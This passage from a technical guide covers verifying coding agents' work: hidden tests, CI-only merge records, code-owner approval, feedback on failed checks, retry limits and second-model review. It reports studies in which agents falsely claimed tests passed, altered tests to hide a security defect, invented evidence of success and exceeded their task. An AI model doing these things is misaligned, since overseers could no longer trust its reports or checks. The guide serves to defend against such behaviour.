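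Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. As with any test suite, each retry gives a wrong change another chance to pass by luck, and the agent usually learns something from the failures. A single verdict on the whole set gives at most one bit of information per round, but separate verdicts on 20 tests can give up to 20 bits, and error messages give more. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) traces the general point to 2015 research by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt, who showed that a held-out data set loses its statistical guarantees when people keep optimising against it.

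Visible feedback carries a similar risk. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the pass rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

Hidden tests work best as a final check that runs once or twice per change. When a hidden test finds a fault, the agent usually has to see that test to repair the code. *TDAD* makes failing hidden tests visible for this reason, so somebody has to write replacements. Someone other than the agent must also update the hidden tests whenever a function's name or format changes. This may be too much work for a small team, except in the riskiest parts of the code.

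### Testing a compiler for signs of fitting

New tests can also show whether finished code was fitted to the tests used during development. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tried this on Axon, a compiler that Claude Code had written under human supervision. Development had relied on the Livermore benchmarks, a small set of numerical routines, so the agent could have produced a compiler that handled little else.

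Much of the Axon compiler has machine-checked proofs in Lean. Whenever it optimises a program, it also produces a certificate, a formal argument that the new version behaves like the old one. If a checker, itself proved correct, rejects the certificate, the compiler discards the optimisation. The parser, the code that prints assembly language and the model of the processor have no such proofs.

Rinard's system generated random programs in 30-minute rounds and recorded every failure. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the causes, and the next round used new random programs. Testing stopped after one round without a defect for the parser and the processor model, and after eight such rounds in a row for the certificates.

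| Part of the compiler | First round | Repairs | Last tests after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | 6,760 of 8,200 programs exposed a defect | 5 | 4,600 programs, no defects |
| Parser and program printer | All 13.77 million programs failed | 4 | 18.1 million programs, no defects |
| Optimisations and certificate checker | 21 kinds of rejected certificate | 14 | 3,758 programs, no new rejections |

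A handful of faults caused nearly all of the many failures in the first round. Every parser failure, for instance, came from the way the first line declared its variables. Axon stopped failing after 23 repairs, whereas a compiler fitted to its benchmarks should keep failing in new ways on new programs. Rinard also examined the code of each repair and found no sign of fitting in either the compiler or the repairs. The sessions that produced the repairs cost about $171 at list prices.

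Some of the defects were serious. The processor model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order, so valid proofs described behavior that no real processor has. Another defect could overwrite a value still in use, but the checker had rejected the certificates, so it affected no compiled program.

The result is fairly convincing for programs like the random ones, but less so for others, because a coding agent also wrote the test generators. A clean round also doesn't show that the compiler optimises well. In two cases the agent stopped the rejections by making the compiler skip an optimisation. Few kinds of software make it this easy to generate millions of new test cases.

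Eight of the repairs changed the certificate checker itself. That would normally be alarming, but it was acceptable here because each repair needed a new proof that the checker was still correct, and Lean checked the proof. A person still has to review what the proof establishes, including the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The repair to the number ordering restated one of those assumptions.

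### Accepting only CI's record

Merge rules should use CI results, not the agent's report. In Dhuri's trials with the rules file, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, but two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, and Codex had followed the one that added an unrequested requirement. The 11 steps came from only four projects, since later steps inherited the first mistake. Someone reading only Codex's reports would have had no reason to doubt any of them.

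The recorded check results also need protection. By default, any person or agent with write access to a GitHub repository can set the status of any check. GitHub lets administrators accept a check's result from only one application, which should be the CI service. The result must also belong to the exact commit that will merge.

### Whose approval counts

Somebody has to be able to change the tests and rules, so the strongest safeguard is to control who approves such changes. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns owners to paths, and administrators can require an owner's approval for any change to them. A shop's file might look like this:

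```
*              @shop/developers
/tests/        @shop/test-owners
/semgrep/      @shop/security
/Makefile      @shop/platform
/AGENTS.md     @shop/platform
/.github/      @shop/platform
```

The last line that matches a file decides its owner. The final line covers the CI definitions and also CODEOWNERS itself, if the team keeps it in that directory. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a pull request uses the version of the file on the branch it will merge into, so it can't change the rule for its own approval. If nobody owns the file, though, it could change the rule for the next pull request. GitHub quietly skips a line with invalid syntax and leaves a path without an owner if the team name is misspelled.

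AGENTS.md is on the list because it can contain instructions for an automated reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot reads these instructions from the pull request's own branch, so a change can alter the policy used to review it. Teams that sort changes by risk should also assign an owner to the sorting rules.

Separation of duties means that no single party can both make a change and approve it. Requiring two approvals doesn't guarantee this if automated accounts can supply them. If an agent opens a pull request and two bots approve it, the requirement is met without any person reviewing the change. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop automated workflows from approving changes, but left their approvals counting by default to avoid breaking existing projects. Since September 2026, administrators can also let Copilot's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot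 code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). That option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain paths.

Anthropic therefore advises teams to require code owners' approval, give every path an owner, and allow only people as owners. It also recommends cancelling approvals when new commits arrive, letting no one bypass the rules, and keeping owners' credentials away from agents, since GitHub treats an agent logged in as an owner as that owner.

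A person and the agent working for that person should also count as one party. If a developer asks Copilot for a pull request, GitHub does not count that developer's approval, so someone else has to approve. Teams that run other agents under separate accounts need an equivalent rule. The highest level of *Source*, part of the SLSA security standard for software supply chains, goes further and requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

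### When the test itself has to change

Suppose the shop raises its limit for free delivery from 50 to 60. An existing test checks that an order of 50 is delivered free, so correct new code will fail it. The agent can't finish the task unless the test changes, but if it could edit the test freely, it could make any code pass. Splitting the change into two steps solves this, with a person approving the new expected result before the agent writes the code.

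1. The team creates a branch for the task, with the same protection as the main branch. The first pull request to it changes only the tests. An order of 50 now costs 5, an order of 59 costs 5, and an order of 60 is free. The agent may draft this.
2. CI runs the new tests on the old code. The tests for 50 and 59 must fail, and everything else must pass, including the test for 60, which was already free.
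3. The owner of the tests compares the three values with the decision to raise the limit and approves them.
4. The agent writes the code in a second pull request, and CI rejects it if it touches a test.
5. Both parts go to the main branch together, so the main branch never contains a failing test. The owner only has to confirm that the tests are the ones already approved.

The owner should check each test change before approving it, even if earlier changes were sound. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents kept notes from ten sessions in which repairing a test was the right fix. They then encountered a correct test that exposed a security defect. Agents with notes hid the defect in 33 of 60 episodes, mostly by altering tests, while agents without notes did so in none of 15. A tool that looks only for deleted tests or assertions would have missed most of these edits, so the owner has to read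 the changed inputs and expected values.

A blanket ban on changing tests also holds up many harmless changes. New features need new tests, and renaming a function means updating every test that calls it. Teams can let the agent add test files in a separate directory while protecting the existing ones. They can also put a rename in its own pull request, where no expected value should change.

The agent also needs a way to report that a test is wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate of passing contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, so this option can't replace write protection. Someone also has to answer each request, and the task waits until they do.

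## What should a failed check tell the agent, and when should it stop retrying?

A failed check tells the agent that something is wrong and usually includes some diagnosis of the problem. The verdict alone is useful to an agent that treats its task as finished. In BOBA, for example, agents' results improved when they were told only that verification had failed. A good diagnosis can help a lot more, but a poor one can leave the agent worse off than the verdict alone.

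### What a diagnosis adds

In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models faulty Python functions, each with a description of what it should do, and asked for one repair. Only the feedback varied. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two of the models on the original 394 tasks. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed their tests after the repair.

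| Feedback | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, replication | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 61.7 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| A bare statement that the code is wrong | 58.2 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Pylint output | 55.6 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Review comments by GPT-4o-mini | 50.1 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 56.0 |

In the replication, test output raised Claude's repair rate by about four points compared with the bare statement, while pylint output lowered it by nearly seven. Both papers call the pylint output "compiler feedback", but pylint is a linter, and many of its warnings are unrelated to why a test fails. In one example, the faulty code passed too many arguments to a function. The test output showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. Pylint instead reported unused arguments, and the model didn't fix the fault.

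The bare statement probably did so well because the model also had the function's description and, once it knew there was a fault, could look for where the code and the description disagreed. Test output helped more when that disagreement was hard to find. In the replication, GPT-4o's repair rate on short, self-contained puzzles was almost the same with test output (78.7%) as with the bare statement (79.3%), but on functions that depend on other code in their projects, test output raised it from 35.7% to 42.1%.

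Lalonde and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 faulty Java programs. It repaired 43 of the 50 programs with logic faults after the bare statement and 41 after test output, not a significant difference. One likely reason is that the Java tests used a plain true-or-false assertion, whose failure message contains neither the expected value nor the actual one. The model had also created the faults itself, so they may have been easy for it to recognise.

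A correct diagnosis helps an agent much more than test output does. The current version of *FeedbackEval* includes 178 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and one type of feedback it tests is comments from a reviewing model that was given the correct solution. Averaged over five models, those comments led to a working repair in 58.4% of cases, compared with 47.6% for test output and 43.5% for a bare statement that the code was wrong. When the reviewing model wasn't given the solution, its comments did no better than the bare statement, at 43.4%. The comments based on the solution may have given part of it away, so 58.4% is close to a best case.

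These models are all old, and each had one repair attempt and no tools. A current agent can rerun a failing test and print whatever the message left out, so the exact content of the message probably matters less.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to current practice. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini worked on 75 real Python bugs and could run the relevant tests itself. It failed in 181 of 449 attempts, and each failure was retried from the original code. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them. Giving the agent a transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written from it, or an automatic digest of the test errors raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The lesson required an extra model call and did no better than the transcript.

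A bare notice that the last attempt had failed made no significant difference either. The BOBA agents may have gained more from a similar notice because they could not run the hidden tests and because they continued from their own code instead of starting over.

Detailed feedback may also encourage narrow repairs. When Ye and colleagues checked the successful retries against the full test suites, those given the previous test output had more often broken other tests. This comparison was unplanned, so it is weak evidence, but it is still a good reason to run the regression tests after every repair, not only the test that failed.

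### Listing the alternatives

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found a much larger effect, though not on a coding task. Their system, VeriHarness, had two small open models play 50 short text-adventure games. Each model submitted a plan of up to four commands and could try again if it failed, with at most four calls per game. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic error message identified only the command that was not allowed. The fullest version also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point.

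| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and the labelled format made almost no difference. But a list of 12 commands that includes the winning one is close to a hint, and most programming errors have more possible fixes than that.

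A check with access to the valid names or values can include them in its error message. For example, when an agent calls `read_toml`, a method that doesn't exist on Python's `Path`, the message could add that `read_text` and `read_bytes` do. A failing test can usually report only the expected and observed values.

Advice can also help without matching the failure. Code-as-policy agents act by writing programs, typically to control a robot. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), guided retries recovered 85.3% of 252 failures within five attempts, while unguided retries recovered 68.3%. Retries with guidance meant for a different kind of failure recovered 86.1%, as did retries that used the same fixed text every time. If a fixed text works that well, a team might do better to put it in the original prompt.

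### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a feedback system for agents that make changes across thousands of software components without direct supervision. The agent has one tool for verifying its work and isn't told what that tool runs. The harness chooses the checks based on the files it finds. If it finds `pom.xml` in the main directory, for instance, it runs the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool.

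Spotify's verifiers format, build and test the code. Many use text patterns to pick out the most relevant errors from a long build log, and return only a short message when everything passes. This keeps the details of each build system out of the agent's limited context, but it doesn't protect the checks from tampering. The agents also have few commands, so they may find it harder to investigate an unusual failure.

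The agent can call the verifiers at any time, and the harness runs all the relevant ones again before it opens a pull request. If any fail, it shows the user an error instead of opening the pull request.

A reviewing model runs last and compares the diff with the original prompt. It rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in half of those. The most common reason for rejection is that the agent did more than it was asked to do, such as refactoring code or disabling flaky tests. Spotify had not yet evaluated the reviewing model when it published these figures, so the figures don't show how many of the rejections were right.

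### Order, length and repeatability

Running quick checks first saves time because a change that fails one of them never reaches the slower ones. Suppose a build takes 20 seconds and rejects 30% of changes, while the tests take 600 seconds and reject 40%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, building first takes 20 + 0.7 × 600 = 440 seconds on average, while testing first takes 600 + 0.6 × 20 = 612 seconds. In general, the best order runs checks from lowest to highest running time divided by the share of changes rejected, which puts a slow check that rejects almost nothing last.

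The harness should make one exception and run the type checker even if the linter has already failed, then return both sets of errors together. Each round of repair needs at least one model call, which may cost more than several quick checks.

Reviews by a model belong after the fixed checks, partly because of cost and partly because their objections may be wrong and, unlike compiler errors, need to be checked. Claude Code's `/ship` command follows up on a pull request after the agent has opened it. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), it treats a comment from another bot as a claim to check against the code.

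A failure message should be short but complete enough to act on. For the faulty `moving_averages` function, it could be:

```
FAILED    1 of 214 tests
Test      window_of_two (tests/averages.rs, line 12)
Input     [1, 2, 3, 4], window 2
Expected  [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]
Observed  [1.5, 2.5]
Full log  logs/run-0412.txt
```

The harness should shorten the logs, because an agent that filters its own logs can remove the evidence of failure, as happened when the linter report read "All clean". The harness should also use the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, to decide whether the check passed. Otherwise, an error that matches none of the text patterns could produce an empty message that looks like a pass. For hidden tests, the message has to contain less.

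The same code should also produce the same message each time. Timestamps, temporary file names and errors listed in a different order make an old failure look new to the agent and to any program that counts repeated failures. Flaky tests cause the same problem and need to be fixed first.

### Setting a retry budget

*FeedbackEval* also let models repair their code three times, with new feedback after each failure. Given test output on the 178 SWE-bench bugs, the five models had repaired an average of 50.3% after one round, 55.2% after two and 56.8% after three. The second round fixed about one in ten of the remaining bugs, but the third fixed only about one in 28. An agent with tools may keep improving for longer, but it will still tend to make the easy repairs first.

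More attempts may achieve nothing if the agent gets no new information. On 15 of the VeriHarness games, neither model won more games when the limit was doubled from four calls to eight if it received only the basic error message. With the fuller feedback, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

Model calls are cheap compared with an engineer's time, so it may seem sensible to retry many times anyway. But each retry is also another chance for a wrong change to pass. If a retry produces a correct change with probability *r* and a false pass with probability *w*, its expected value is

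*rV* − *wL* − *c*

where *V* is the value of a correct change, *L* is the loss from a wrong one and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *V* is $30, *L* is $100, *c* is $0.50 and *w* is 2%. If *r* is 10%, the retry is worth $0.50. If *r* falls to 3.6%, the retry loses $1.42, because correct changes bring in only $1.08 on average while false passes cost $2.00. The figures are only illustrative, but a team can estimate its own from its logs by recording how many changes pass in each round and how many of those later turn out to be wrong.

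Failures to run a check need a separate retry limit. If a check loses its connection, it gives no result, so the agent has no reason to edit the code. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a harness that automatically retries such an operation after one second and again after two, then lets the agent decide what to do. In 102 runs with temporary faults, the agent recovered every time even without the automatic retries. Their main benefit may therefore be to keep these errors from using up the repair budget.

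### Continuing or starting again

An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault can waste any number of attempts trying to fix it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that they often made a series of plausible repairs aimed at the wrong cause. It recommends that an agent reconsider its diagnosis once a repair has gone on much longer than successful repairs usually do. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, so more attempts may also end in a false report.

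The harness can detect some of these loops by recording the failing test, the type of error and its location after each round. If the same failure survives two different repairs, the agent should stop editing and test its explanation, for instance by printing the value it believes is wrong. A failure that disappears and later returns suggests that two repairs are undoing each other, as when the auditors of `grep` disagreed about negative limits. The agent has a reason to continue if the list of failures keeps getting shorter.

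Early signs in a run are a poor guide to whether the agent should start again. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by three open models in two harnesses. They looked at each run after 20,000 tokens of text, by which point most agents in the largest data set had run tests and about a third had edited code. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, their predictors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

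They then used the recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if a monitor had replaced the less promising half with fresh attempts. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, letting every run continue solved 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points more tasks than restarting. Restarting did worse mainly because it discarded the work already done and left only 55,000 tokens for the new attempt.

Restarting works better when the agent keeps edits from the abandoned run. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, whose success rate was 66.6% without restarts, 66.8% when it restarted from nothing, and 71.8% when it carried over the edits.

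None of these restarts followed a failed external check, so the evidence is inconclusive about what to do after one. A reasonable policy is to continue while the failures are changing, allow one fresh start with the failure record when they stop changing, and then call a person. More attempts by the same agent often fail. Of the 181 failures that Ye and colleagues retried, 63 stayed unsolved under all five of their main conditions.

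Some failures, such as a test that contradicts the specification or a missing permission, should go to a person without a retry. The person should receive the diff, the full log of the last failure and a list of the explanations the agent has already ruled out. Without that list, they may investigate the same explanations again.

### More than fifty rounds overnight

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how agents review every pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team, and how authors often have Claude fix what the reviewers find. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review in a single night, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, the team then changed the reviewer to stop after three rounds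 and ask the author to rethink the change.

The findings in a long series may be real faults rather than false alarms. In paddo's own system, which had no limit on review rounds, each review of one large pull request found more faults in the code for refunds. Many were real, but paddo suspects that some came from the previous round's fixes. In either case, the author probably needs to simplify or split the change, but a reviewer that reports one fault at a time may never suggest this.

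Three rounds would have been too few to finish Abenhaïm's project, where audits were still leading to corrections after the tenth. Even so, a change that reaches the limit without passing should stay unmerged until the author has redesigned it or a person has decided that more rounds are worthwhile.

The limit should also cover the number of rounds, because agents can run many in a short time. Claude Code's `/ship` watches a pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks and review comments. It stops earlier if someone merges or closes the pull request or enters `/ship stop`. At the pace of that one night, seven days would allow about 350 rounds.

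## What does a second agent add by reviewing only the diff?

The reviewers in these long loops are usually agents too, and the context they are given affects which problems they find. In a clean-diff review, the reviewer gets the requirement, the diff and the code base, but not the conversation in which the author wrote the change.

When the shop raises its free-delivery limit to 60, an order of exactly 60 should be delivered free. Suppose the agent restates this rule as "free above 60" and writes `total > 60`. A reviewer who reads the conversation sees code that matches the plan, whereas one who has only the requirement and the diff is more likely to check an order of exactly 60 and find the fault.

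### How a clean-diff review works

1. The harness records the exact commit under review. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides, recommends this even when the reviewer can read the repository. Otherwise the author may add commits while the review is running.
2. The harness starts a new session with no conversation history. It also leaves out the pull request's description if the author agent wrote it, because that text contains the author's reasoning.
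3. The reviewer receives the requirement in the user's own words, the diff, and read access to the code base. It needs the code base because a change can break a caller that the diff doesn't show.
4. The prompt asks for faults with evidence. Each finding should give the line, an input that triggers the fault, the result the requirement calls for and the result the code gives. Here, that would be "an order of 60 costs 5 but should be free".
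5. A script or another session checks each finding against the unchanged code and drops those that don't hold up.
6. The harness posts the surviving findings, and the author makes any edits. The UT Austin slides also reserve editing for the author.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Farrag asked a Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, to review 300 short programs and allowed it to run code. The agent used commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This tests the correction but does not show whether the original program has the reported fault.

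Extra context can also mislead a reviewer. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a correct PHP patch that drew warnings when organised but unverified notes accompanied the diff and the issue. Test results seem safer. According to Farrag, five of the six reviewers in that study rejected fewer acceptable patches when they received official test results instead of unchecked notes, and two then judged every patch correctly. But the official tests had determined which patches counted as acceptable, so the reviewers practically had the answers. In Farrag's own experiment, running the examples in the requirement and showing reviewers the results reduced false alarms by only 1.5 percentage points.

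### One purpose per diff

The diff should also have one purpose and no unrelated edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) classified the unnecessary edits in agents' patches. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% were in test files, where a reviewer may welcome them, and 21% were in code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% were in code.

A reviewer can't safely skip the unneeded code, because 89% of it changed what the program does. The agents' new tests also checked it poorly, catching only 31.2% of the faults that the researchers planted in it, compared with 73.2% of those planted in needed code.

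Suppose the agent that raised the delivery limit also renamed a variable in twelve files, reformatted a page of code and changed how prices are rounded. The author splits this diff by checking, for each hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines), whether the requirement would fail without it. The requirement depends on the new limit and its tests, so they stay together.

The author moves the rename to a separate pull request that merges first. The reformatting can go in a third pull request, which a reviewer can check by running the formatter on the old code and comparing the result with the pull request. Nobody asked for the new rounding, so the author removes it or proposes it as a new task with its own requirement.

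Each pull request has to build and pass its tests without the later ones. If two parts only work together, they belong in the same diff. Finally, the author merges all the parts in a scratch copy and compares the result with the original change. The only difference should be the rounding. Any other difference means the split lost or altered a hunk.

An agent can do most of this sorting, since CI and the final comparison will expose many of its mistakes. It is even easier to tell the agent at the start to note other problems instead of fixing them.

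Some clutter can be removed from a diff automatically. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's internal review system, which removes generated files, compressed web scripts and lock files (lists of exact package versions) before any agent reads the diff. The system keeps database migrations, even those generated by a tool, because they change the structure of stored data. A team that hides lock files from reviewers needs another check for malware in new packages.

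### Does a new session help?

The coding agent's conversation contains every assumption behind the change, including the wrong ones. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that such a conversation often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the finished work and a review prompt may take about 5,000. A model reviewing in a new session therefore has less to read and sees fewer assumptions that it might accept without checking.

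Models also seem to judge work more leniently when they take it to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated patches for SWE-bench issues from 0 to 10, and they rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Reviewing the diff in a new session that doesn't name the author should remove this effect.

The direct evidence that new sessions find more faults is weaker than these arguments suggest. *Cross-Context Review* used ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. For example, one function that counted working days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed each piece under four conditions.

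| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, work and original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

A review in a new session did better than a second review in the same session, and this was the only comparison that held up across runs. The new-session review was not significantly better than a single review in the same session. The first version of the paper reported that it was, but that result came from one of three runs.

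Even the surviving comparison changes the language as well as the session. The model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones. The second version also excludes one run of the single same-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Including that run would have made the new session's advantage significant.

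A reviewer of real changes needs to know what the user asked for, because the code alone doesn't reveal a feature that the author forgot. The third row might suggest that a reviewer does better without the requirement, but a planted error such as the Saturday bug is visible in the code itself.

### Same model or a different one?

A reviewer in a new session doesn't see the author's reasoning, but if it runs the same model, it has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. When paddo compared models, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Several reviewers running the same model may therefore all miss the same fault.

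It is less clear whether models also favour their own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 models judged pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between solutions to short Python problems. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but DeepSeek also chose Claude's 64.2% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documented code, and the researchers found no significant preference once they made the style uniform. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the bias is clearest when models score free-form text. Requiring a code reviewer to supply a failing input leaves less room for such preferences.

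In BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta had models review code in new sessions and let them write and run tests. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code. The three GPT models still accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between how often they accepted their own wrong implementations and other models'.

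The case for using a different model is weaker than this suggests, because the GPT models also rejected more of other models' correct code. They rejected 45–61% of it, compared with 14–34% of their own. Their rejection rate was 30 to 36 percentage points higher for other models' wrong code than for their own, and 27 to 31 points higher for correct code. For these three models, reviewing a different author's code mostly made the review stricter and hardly improved how well it told right from wrong.

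*Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) found a clearer advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex. GPT-5.5 found a larger share of the known serious bugs in Claude's code, and Claude found a larger share in Codex's. If one model had been the better reviewer overall, it would have done better on both sets. Claude's changes more often had missing behaviour, which GPT-5.5 was better at spotting.

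Caridad works for Greptile, which sells code review and has since added a feature that sends each change to a model other than the one that wrote it. The study also measured only the bugs found, so it doesn't show whether the different model raised more false alarms.

### When the reviewer rewrites the code

A reviewer's strength may matter more than its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 recent competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything, and it had to return either the draft unchanged or a complete corrected program.

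| Author | Reviewer | Programs passing, before and after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83, 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83, 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106, 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106, 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude's drafts included 106 correct programs and only ten wrong ones. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the correct programs, more than the ten it could have fixed, so adding a second model made the result worse. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a running median with a new one that failed. The researchers had the impression, which they did not measure, that reviewers helped when they repaired one detail and did harm when they started again.

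The best result with a reviewer checking GPT-5.5's drafts was 104, while Claude alone reached 106 at about half the cost. A team that can choose its author model may therefore gain more from a better author than from adding a reviewer. At least one of the fixes was trivial, since the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the program from being read.

The experiment's format probably encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer could not simply report a fault. The tasks were self-contained, and each model is now at least one version out of date. Still, the 13 broken programs are a good reason to have reviewers report faults and leave the edits to the author, who can run the tests.

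### How often do reviewers reject correct code?

Asking the reviewer for an explanation and a fix gives the code's author more to work with, but it may also encourage the reviewer to find fault. Jin and Chen reported this effect in a 2026 study in which models judged short programs against written requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a corrected program. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, using the same programs and prompts and adding Java translations.

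| Share of correct programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, scored the same way | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after checking labels with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after also investigating disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The longer prompt increased false alarms in every row, but the size of the problem depends heavily on how programs are judged correct. One of the original benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag later found that 79 programs that were still counted as correct after the first check failed on valid inputs, so many of the apparent false alarms had been right.

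The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden faults mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected. Removing the faulty programs found this way from the "correct" group lowers the count of false alarms, while faulty programs that every reviewer accepted stay in the group.

Reviewers rejected faulty programs 3,643 times, and 93.1% of their corrected versions passed the tests. Their edits to programs that were already correct were riskier.

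On these figures, if 10 of 100 programs were faulty, either prompt would catch about 9.9 of them. The verdict-only prompt would reject 3.3 correct programs. The longer prompt would reject 5.3 but supply 9.2 working repairs. The longer prompt seems worth using if the author checks each finding first, but not if an agent applies every edit automatically.

Reviewers of project code do far worse. If 10 of 100 changes were wrong, then at the rates from BOBA, Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about two of the wrong changes and seven of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject six of the wrong changes, but also 53 of the 90 correct ones. Because it rejects wrong and correct changes about equally often, its rejection is almost no evidence of a fault. The rates in a company's own code could lie anywhere in this range, so a team should measure them before it lets a reviewing agent block a merge.

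A second review removes only some of the false alarms. When Farrag's reviewers judged a correct program again after rejecting it, they accepted it in 28 of 167 cases.

### A log from one developer

The strongest-sounding figure in favor of a second model comes from paddo, who has Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes that Claude has already reviewed. Over about five weeks, 29 of 51 such reviews found a serious bug. In one case, Codex and Grok each noticed that the program counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out.

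Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change, though. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so the second model may have found bugs that did not exist when Claude reviewed the code. The Claude reviews also ran at medium effort.

Claude decided which findings were real and rejected about one in four. A small model then extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of those counts. Nobody ran a second Claude review for comparison, so we can't tell from the log how much of the result came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the change again. Paddo's examples do show that a change can pass one agent's review with serious faults still in it.

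### Anthropic's parallel reviewers

Anthropic sells a more elaborate version of clean-diff review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from Anthropic, describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a checking stage filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. The system posts one summary and comments on particular lines, but leaves approval to a person. The product launched on 9 March 2026, according to davidleitw, whose page promotes a tool that uses Codex for review.

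Before Anthropic used the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

Small pull requests seem to get more findings per changed line than large ones. Those with fewer than 50 changed lines averaged 0.5 findings, or more than 10 per 1,000 lines. Those with over 1,000 changed lines averaged 7.5 findings, or fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines. Reviewers may miss more in large diffs, or large diffs may contain more routine code.

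### Cloudflare's specialised reviewers

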